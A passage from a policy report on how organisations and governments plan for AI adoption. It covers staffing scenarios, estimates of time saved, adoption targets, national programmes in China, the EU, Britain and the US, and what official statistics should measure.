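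### Central direction and local experiment

The case for local experiment is that people who do a job are the most likely to find uses for AI in it. A head office that chooses ten uses in advance will miss some that a caseworker would find. It will also have trouble supporting everyone. The organisers of the cross-government trial decided they could not manage 20,000 users centrally and left support to the departments, although this made users' experience uneven.

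But what one team learns does not spread by itself. Moe, Berntzen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2, which has about 1,000 employees, for *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation*. Teams tried out AI on their own, and the company had only weak ways to share what they learned. In an internal survey, 92% of respondents in one editorial unit used AI, compared with 59% in another. The units produce different kinds of content, so some of that gap may be justified.

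One software team at TV 2 wrote its own guidelines for AI, but its members still disagreed about what was acceptable. After a fault that they linked to AI-written code, a sceptical developer began checking an enthusiast's work more closely, and others became reluctant to review code they suspected was AI-written. The enthusiast stopped promoting the tools, and the team carried out none of its planned experiments. This is only one team, and the company had picked it as an example of problems. But a rule from outside the team on how to test and review AI-written code might have spared the two developers having to settle the question between themselves.

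The British government has moved towards a more centralised approach to AI. Its AI Exemplars programme supported many separate projects, and the Government Digital Service found that departments could run pilots successfully but were slow to expand them. Departments kept having the same problems with procurement, data and proof of value, and several did similar work in parallel. The government is now shifting to fewer, larger projects. This should reduce duplication, but it also makes each choice matter more. The National Audit Office warns that large digital programmes lasting several years leave much more room for error, and a central team can easily choose the wrong use.

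The centre can sensibly handle the things that vary little from job to job, such as contracts, security rules, connections to shared data and methods of evaluation, and let teams choose how to use AI. It should also pay someone to visit the teams and collect what they have found, because nobody in a busy team has that job.

### Staffing plans

Forecasts of job cuts have so far exceeded the measured effects. Most executives report that AI has not changed their headcount, although they expect small cuts in the next few years. The British government expects digital technology and AI to bring efficiencies of £45 billion a year, according to the National Audit Office's *Effective government workforce planning is key*. That equals about 17% of the £260 billion it spends on public sector staff, though not all of the savings would have to come from staff.

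The National Audit Office advises organisations to test several scenarios and to plan staffing together with budgets. Suppose the association has 40 caseworkers. If complaints grow by a share g and redesigned work saves a share s of the hours, it will need

40 × (1 + g) × (1 − s)

caseworkers. The table gives the results, rounded to whole people.

| Hours saved | Complaints unchanged | Complaints up 10% |
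|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 44 |
| 5% | 38 | 42 |
| 15% | 34 | 37 |

Complaints may well increase, because AI also makes it easier for tenants to write them. The National Audit Office warns that public bodies could receive more submissions, many of them repeated or of poor quality. Planners who count only the association's own savings could leave it short of staff.

If four caseworkers leave in an ordinary year, the association can go from 40 caseworkers to 34 in two years without dismissing anyone. It can decide whether to fill each vacancy as it arises, using measured savings instead of forecasts. If it cut six posts now and the savings failed to appear, it would have to hire and train new people.

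Leaving junior posts empty often does the least immediate harm, but it means fewer people will be ready to approve settlements in ten years. In the Wharton survey, 43% of leaders worried that generative AI would weaken skills such as writing and analysis. They did not expect to need fewer entry-level staff.

### Why staff should take part in the redesign

*Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026), a Wharton review of 197 articles on what makes employees willing to use AI, distinguishes between being willing to use AI, formally adopting it, and how much people then use it. Trust in the tool comes up most often as a condition for use, and fear of losing one's job is the second most important personal factor. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell recommend training before, during and after a rollout, and finding enthusiastic employees early who can show others how to use the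 tool. They also suggest offering new skills and career paths to reduce people's fear for their jobs. The review identifies which factors matter but not how much each one matters, so planners cannot use it to decide whether to spend the next dollar on training or on a more reliable tool.

Fear of job losses is a particular problem for redesign, because the organisation needs its staff to say which steps are unnecessary. A caseworker who thinks this will cost a colleague's job has a reason to keep quiet, like the developer who hid that a task had taken 16 minutes and took a long weekend. At TV 2, one interviewee recalled telling a colleague that "before long neither of us will have a job anymore". Staff who take part can at least help decide what happens to the saved time. They also know why odd-looking steps exist, such as a second signature added after a fraud.

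The evidence that participation makes people more willing to change is suggestive but not strong. In the European survey, people with more say at work were more likely to use generative AI, but their workplaces may differ in other ways. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell cover a study of whether medical staff accept AI more readily if they help develop it. Neither study tests what happens when a firm asks its staff to redesign their own jobs.

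Asking staff to take part is easy, but they will notice if managers have already decided on the cuts. The association could promise that nobody will lose their job over the next two years because of time saved with AI. With four caseworkers leaving each year, it could keep that promise even if the redesign saved 15% of their hours.

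## What governments can plan for

A government can pay for training, subsidise software, change regulations and publish examples, but it cannot redesign the housing association's complaints process. It also has to forecast tax revenue, jobs and training places several years ahead. Most governments have so far set targets for adoption, because official surveys already measure it.

### What an adoption target would add

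In their seven-country survey, Bick and colleagues asked everyone who had used generative AI for work in the previous week how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. They counted "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five. In the United States, 37.1% of workers had used AI that week, and they saved 6.1% of their hours on average. The other 62.9% saved nothing, so the saving across all workers was

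0.371 × 0.061 ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3% of working hours. The figure was 1.8% in Britain and 1.0% in France, and averaged 1.4% across the six European countries. Most of this variation comes from the number of users, because savings per user differed much less, from 4.8% to 6.1%.

Suppose a European government wants to match the United States and raises the share of workers who use AI by 11 percentage points, which is the average gap between the two. Users in the seven countries saved 5.8% of their hours on average, so the campaign would save

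0.11 × 0.058 ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6% of all working hours. Spread over five years, that is little more than 0.1% a year. Even this may be optimistic, since people who start using AI only after a campaign probably have less to gain than those who started by themselves. If only a quarter of the saved time became output, as in the budget for 1,000 licences, the campaign would raise output by less than 0.2%.

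The United States could get the same 0.6% without any new users if its current users saved 7.8% of their hours instead of 6.1%, which is about 40 minutes more in a 40-hour week. An adoption target does not measure that kind of progress.

### Can workers judge the time they save?

People can be badly wrong about how much time a tool saves them. In 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI, published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Newer tools might well have saved them time, but the trial is still a reason to be cautious about relying on people's own estimates.

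Bick and colleagues checked their figures against eight studies that measured the effect of AI on output or speed, mostly in experiments. The gains ranged from 5% to 96%, with an average of 31%. Workers in the survey used AI for 3.19 hours a week and reported saving 1.92 hours, or 0.6 hours for each hour of use. Bick and colleagues call this broadly in line with the experiments, but 60% is almost twice the average of 31%. If an hour with AI really saved only 0.31 hours, the American total would fall from 2.3% to about

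2.3 × 0.31 / 0.60 ≈ 1.2%.

There are also reasons to think the workers' figures are about right, or even too low. People can choose the tasks on which AI helps them most, while an experiment usually gives everyone the same task. The researchers also rounded the lowest answers down to zero. But a worker's estimate leaves out the time colleagues spend correcting the result. A planner could reasonably use 1% to 2.5% for the United States in early 2026, as a measure of time saved, not extra output.

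### Industries that use more AI have grown faster

If the savings are real, they should eventually appear in national statistics. Bick and colleagues compared industries across 29 European countries, allowing for each country's and each industry's usual growth. Industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher had 2.2 to 5.2 percentage points more productivity growth in total from 2022 to 2024. They found no such link from 2015 to 2019, before generative AI existed, which makes it less likely that something else explains the result.

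In the United States they could use the share of workers who used AI. An industry with 10 points more users grew 2.9 percentage points more from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, compared with its own earlier trend. By the arithmetic above, 10 points more users should save only

0.10 × 0.058 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6% of hours. The link in the statistics is therefore about five times as large as the workers' own reports can explain. Perhaps AI improves work in ways that people don't count as time saved. It seems more likely that much of the difference comes from other things. Industries that took up AI quickly also tend to have more software and more skilled staff, and some were growing fast for their own reasons. Bick and colleagues stress that they have found an association and not a cause.

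Individual British firms show no such link. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge found almost identical spreads of productivity among firms that used AI and firms that did not. In the British government's latest survey of AI adoption, half of the firms using AI reported modest productivity gains, and only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). Costs had fallen at 24% of these firms and risen at 9%, while 64% saw no immediate effect.

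Forecasts of productivity growth from AI also vary. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) uses an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to productivity growth. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, or a little under 0.5% a year, close to the bottom of that range. A finance ministry would be wise to budget for the lower end.

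### How fast adoption, jobs and skills may change

Two official British sources give very different speeds for adoption. According to Ingham, the share of businesses using AI doubled in a year in the government's survey, from 16% to 32%. If adoption follows the logistic equation, its speed is

b = ln(0.32/0.68) − ln(0.16/0.84) ≈ 0.9.

The ONS found that AI use among firms with at least ten employees rose from 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026, a speed of only 0.5. Starting from 35%, the slower speed leads to 59% of these firms using AI by mid-2028, and the faster one to 77%. Both projections assume that every firm will eventually use AI. In the government's survey, 38% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them. If they are right, use will stop at about 62%. But 51% had said so a year earlier, so many firms have evidently been changing their minds.

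Jobs are harder to forecast than adoption. Bick and colleagues found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and its employment in Europe or the United States. Executives expect the 0.7% cut over three years, but Yotzov and colleagues found that employees expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. In a country with 30 million employees, that would mean losing 210,000 jobs or gaining 150,000. Both numbers are small compared with ordinary turnover. In Britain, which has about that many employees, several hundred thousand people change jobs in a typical quarter.

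The effect could still be severe for some groups without showing up in the averages. The ONS found that firms using AI to improve their operations were more likely than others to have cut staff: 6% had cut jobs, 1% had taken on more staff, and 63% reported no change. A firm can leave junior posts empty without dismissing anyone, so an employment ministry would learn more from tracking particular occupations and age groups than from a national total.

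Firms mostly get AI skills by training the staff they already have. About 40% of medium-sized and large firms in the ONS survey did this, and at most 10% recruited people with AI skills. But only 11% of firms with at least ten employees said that more than half their staff had received any training. Governments should therefore expect more demand for short courses for workers than for new AI degrees, at least for now.

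### The obstacles firms name

Firms that don't use AI and firms that already do name different obstacles. According to Ingham, 65% of non-adopters in the UK government's survey cited the lack of a clear business case or a proven return. Limited skills, expertise or understanding of possible uses held back 67% of firms that used AI and 78% of those planning to. That answer combines a lack of skill with difficulty finding uses. The UK government reported that in the first round of the survey, the most common obstacle was a lack of identified uses, at 71%, while 60% cited limited skills. Both rounds suggest that finding uses is at least as hard for firms as operating the tools.

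The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade interviewed 3,503 businesses by telephone for the survey between January and April 2026, using a sample meant to represent the whole country. The ONS reports much lower figures because it asks only about obstacles that prevented or delayed adoption in the previous three months. Of firms with at least ten employees, 41% reported none.

Smaller firms don't always face the greater obstacles. In the ONS figures, lack of expertise was most common among firms with 100 to 249 employees, about 18% of which named it, while cost held back between 7% and 14% of firms in every size group. In the first round of the government's survey, 90% of large organisations called high cost a significant obstacle, compared with 72% of firms with fewer than ten employees, perhaps because large firms usually have more old systems to connect. These shares must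 have a different base from the 71% above, or cost would have been the most common obstacle, but the comparison by size is still useful.

Small firms doubt more often than larger ones that AI is useful to them. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports the same pattern in the euro area. In the OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, the main obstacles to using digital tools were lack of time, maintenance costs and gaps in skills. The sample was not representative, and 61% of the firms already used AI. Three quarters of these users relied on simple tools for isolated tasks, according to Entnerd's *OECD Study*.

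Small firms still use AI much less than large ones. According to ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, use across the OECD rose from 7% to 17.5% among small firms and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large ones between 2023 and 2025, widening the gap by 11 percentage points. But small firms' odds of using AI grew slightly faster than large firms' odds. If that continues, small firms will reach the large firms' 2025 level in about 2028. Governments would plan quite differently if they treated small firms as three years behind rather than as falling ever further behind.

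The OECD's November outlook names in-house expertise, cost, difficulty connecting AI to existing systems, data protection and legal uncertainty as the main obstacles to AI adoption (reported in Tilo, 2026, *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms*). Governments can do most about the last two, since they write the rules. Nearly 60% of responses to a British government review of technology adoption mentioned uncertainty about policy or regulation, but people who respond to such reviews tend to have complaints about government. In the ONS survey, firms named regulation less often than expertise or cost. Governments can also help with skills and shared data standards, but they can do little about an owner's lack of time and nothing where a firm has correctly judged that AI would not be useful to it.

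### Four national programmes

China, the European Union, Britain and the United States all want firms to use more AI, but they differ considerably in what they count and how they intervene.

| Programme | Target | Main instruments | Acts mainly on | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's AI Plus | Over 70% "penetration" of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | Sector plans, example uses, state-owned firms, local subsidies for computing | Access, with some reorganisation in industry | Effect on output unknown |
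| EU's Apply AI | 75% of firms using cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, a target from an earlier EU programme | About €1 billion from existing funds, advice centres for small firms, help with the EU's AI law | Access and skills | 20% of firms used AI in 2025, too early to reflect the strategy |
| Britain's adoption package | Fastest adoption in the G7, 10 million workers trained by 2030 | Free courses, grants for trials, networks of firms, model factories | Skills and access, with some reorganisation | 1.7 million courses delivered by April 2026 |
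| US AI Action Plan and tax law | No figure for the share of firms | Tax relief on equipment and software, lighter regulation, test centres, training | Access and skills | Use is rising, but nobody can say how much is due to policy |

China's State Council, the national cabinet, set out AI Plus in August 2025. Its targets are the most ambitious of the four, but it is unclear what "penetration" would mean for work. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, a country could reach 90% without any firm changing how it operates. Local officials and managers might also turn a national target into quotas for staff, with results like those at the medical-device company.

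The European Commission launched Apply AI in October 2025. It covers ten industrial sectors and the public sector, and turns a network of existing digital advice centres into places where small firms can try AI. The 75% target is easier to meet than it sounds, because a firm that uses the cloud only to store files counts towards it.

Britain's package gives the most detail on how firms are supposed to learn. The government asked eight "AI champions" from industry to write plans for their sectors, and set aside more than £200 million in June 2026. That is roughly £140 for each of Britain's 1.4 million or so businesses with employees. This can't pay for much reorganisation, so the money has to work mainly by producing examples that other firms copy. A £100 million fund will help firms test British AI products in live operations. The manufacturing champion proposed "lighthouse factories" that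 use AI throughout, so that their suppliers can see how it works.

The expected gains deserve some caution. HVM Catapult's *National pilot to scale industrial AI adoption and boost manufacturing competitiveness* (2026), from a publicly backed manufacturing research network, projects a 2.5% rise in productivity and £5 billion to £6 billion a year in added value. The second figure is probably 2.5% of the £234 billion that manufacturing contributes, so it adds no evidence for the first. The target of 10 million trained workers is probably within reach, but it counts anyone who finishes a short online course, even if their work stays the same. The government that announced the package has left office, so the plans may change.

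The American government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed more training for workers and places where firms can test AI under relaxed rules. A tax law passed the same month lets firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once, which favours spending on machines over spending on redesigning work.

None of the four does much about management, although this may be where firms differ most. In 2023, 20% of British firms in the top tenth for management practices used AI, compared with 2% in the bottom tenth. Bick and colleagues note that the link holds after allowing for firm size, age, industry and region. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that how well a firm is organised is more closely tied to its adoption of AI than to its adoption of other technologies. If organisation is the main constraint, grants for software will mostly go to firms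 that would have bought it anyway.

### What earlier schemes achieved

Governments have offered firms machines, money and advice for decades, so there is some evidence about which of these work. The economist Michela Giorcelli studied a 1950s American programme to help Italian firms after the war. Some firms sent managers to American companies to learn how they worked, while others received modern machines on favourable terms. A sudden budget cut excluded some eligible firms, and Giorcelli used them as a comparison group. Firms that sent managers abroad had higher sales and productivity for at least fifteen years. The firms that got machines also improved, but their lead soon faded.

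Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested management advice among 17 textile firms in India. Consultants spent five months helping some plants with basics such as recording defects and tracking stock, and productivity there rose by 17% in the first year. About eight years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the new practices but were still clearly better run than the comparison plants. These firms had more to learn than most, so the gain would probably be smaller in a rich country.

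This kind of advice is expensive. If it cost £50,000 per firm, Britain's £200 million would reach 4,000 firms out of 1.4 million. A cheaper option is to let firms learn from each other. Jing Cai and Adam Szeidl ran an experiment with 2,820 young Chinese firms, in which randomly chosen managers met in small groups once a month for a year. Their firms' revenue rose by 8.1% compared with firms outside the groups, and the gain persisted a year after the meetings ended. The British government's review of the evidence also found that programmes with a peer group generally worked, and several of the government's sector plans include one. The start-up workshops that Kim and colleagues tested were cheap advice too, since they consisted mainly of examples from other firms.

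Subsidies for software have a weaker record. Britain's Help to Grow: Digital scheme, launched in January 2022, offered small firms up to £5,000 off approved software. The government hoped to reach 100,000 businesses but closed the scheme after about a year because so few had used it. A discount doesn't help much if the owner doesn't know what the software would be for or has no time to install it.

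A public scheme that replaced human advisers with a chatbot could widen the gap between strong and weak firms. In an experiment that Bick and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly chosen entrepreneurs in Kenya a business adviser based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Revenue rose by 15% among those who had been doing well, but fell by 10% among those who had been doing badly. The two groups received similar advice but followed different suggestions. Newer models probably give better advice, but entrepreneurs still have to choose which suggestions to act on.

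### The case for leaving firms alone

A government could also decide not to steer adoption at all. A ministry knows less about an insurer's claims department than the insurer does, and the insurer already has good reason to adopt anything profitable. *More than plug and play* (2026), a paper by Coyle and colleagues, offers some support for this view. It suggests that teams close to the work are better at recognising where AI is useful, unlike with technologies that can be imposed from above. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that firms which leave product development to lower levels use AI more. American workers also use AI more than Europeans do, although the United States has no national target for adoption by firms.

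Early targets could also do harm. If a subsidy pays for chatbots in 2026, firms may build procedures around them just as AI agents make those procedures unnecessary. Early electric factories similarly kept their old drive shafts. Approved product lists also tend to favour current suppliers. The size of the risk for AI is hard to judge, because a firm can cancel a subscription far more easily than it can replace a factory, but procedures and staff habits are harder to change.

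The strongest answer to this case is that firms will probably experiment too little, because each has a reason to let others go first. A firm that works out how to use AI in its claims department pays for the whole experiment, while its competitors can copy the result. This supports paying firms to test uses in public and report their failures as well as their successes, but not telling firms which uses to adopt or setting a deadline for a given share of them to adopt one.

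Governments also influence how firms adopt AI, whether they mean to or not, through procurement, tax and data protection rules. For example, a tax break for equipment but not for training encourages firms to favour equipment. Removing that kind of bias is probably safer than adding a new subsidy to offset it.

### What official statistics should measure next

Statistics offices can now say fairly well how many firms use AI, but not how much work they do with it. The ONS began asking about this in June 2026, and its first answers already change the picture. Among firms with fewer than ten employees, 28% use AI and 17% of those use it extensively. Among firms with at least 250, the figures are 49% and 9%. The share of all firms that use AI extensively is therefore

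0.28 × 0.17 ≈ 4.8% and 0.49 × 0.09 ≈ 4.4%,

so small firms are not behind at all on this measure. Large firms were more often unsure of the answer, and a firm of five can count as an extensive user when three people use ChatGPT. Even so, a policy aimed at closing the gap in adoption may be aimed at the wrong gap.

Bick and colleagues recommend that official surveys also cover management practices, what employers do to support AI use, and what workers use it for. They want American and European surveys to use the same questions, and suggest adding questions about AI to the main American household survey, as the government did for computers in the 1980s. The ONS is considering how to measure AI agents, which will matter more as work passes through systems that employees don't think of as AI. It also aims to decide by March 2027 whether to produce separate national accounts for AI. One difficulty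 is that a free chatbot has no price, so it hardly appears in GDP even when it replaces paid work.

Surveys most need to measure what happens to the time AI saves. A statistics office could ask the same firms every year whether they have changed a procedure because of AI, who got the freed time, and how much the firm now produces. It could then use tax and payroll records to check whether firms that reorganised their work grew faster than firms that only bought licences.

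Governments can also learn from their own programmes if they plan for it at the start. If 3,000 firms apply for 1,000 grants, officials could reject unsuitable applications and choose among the rest by lottery. Comparing the winners with the losers two years later would show what the grants achieved, at little extra cost. The same approach would work for courses and peer groups. Britain intends to pilot schemes before expanding them, but a pilot without a comparison group would leave ministers as uncertain as the Copilot trials did.
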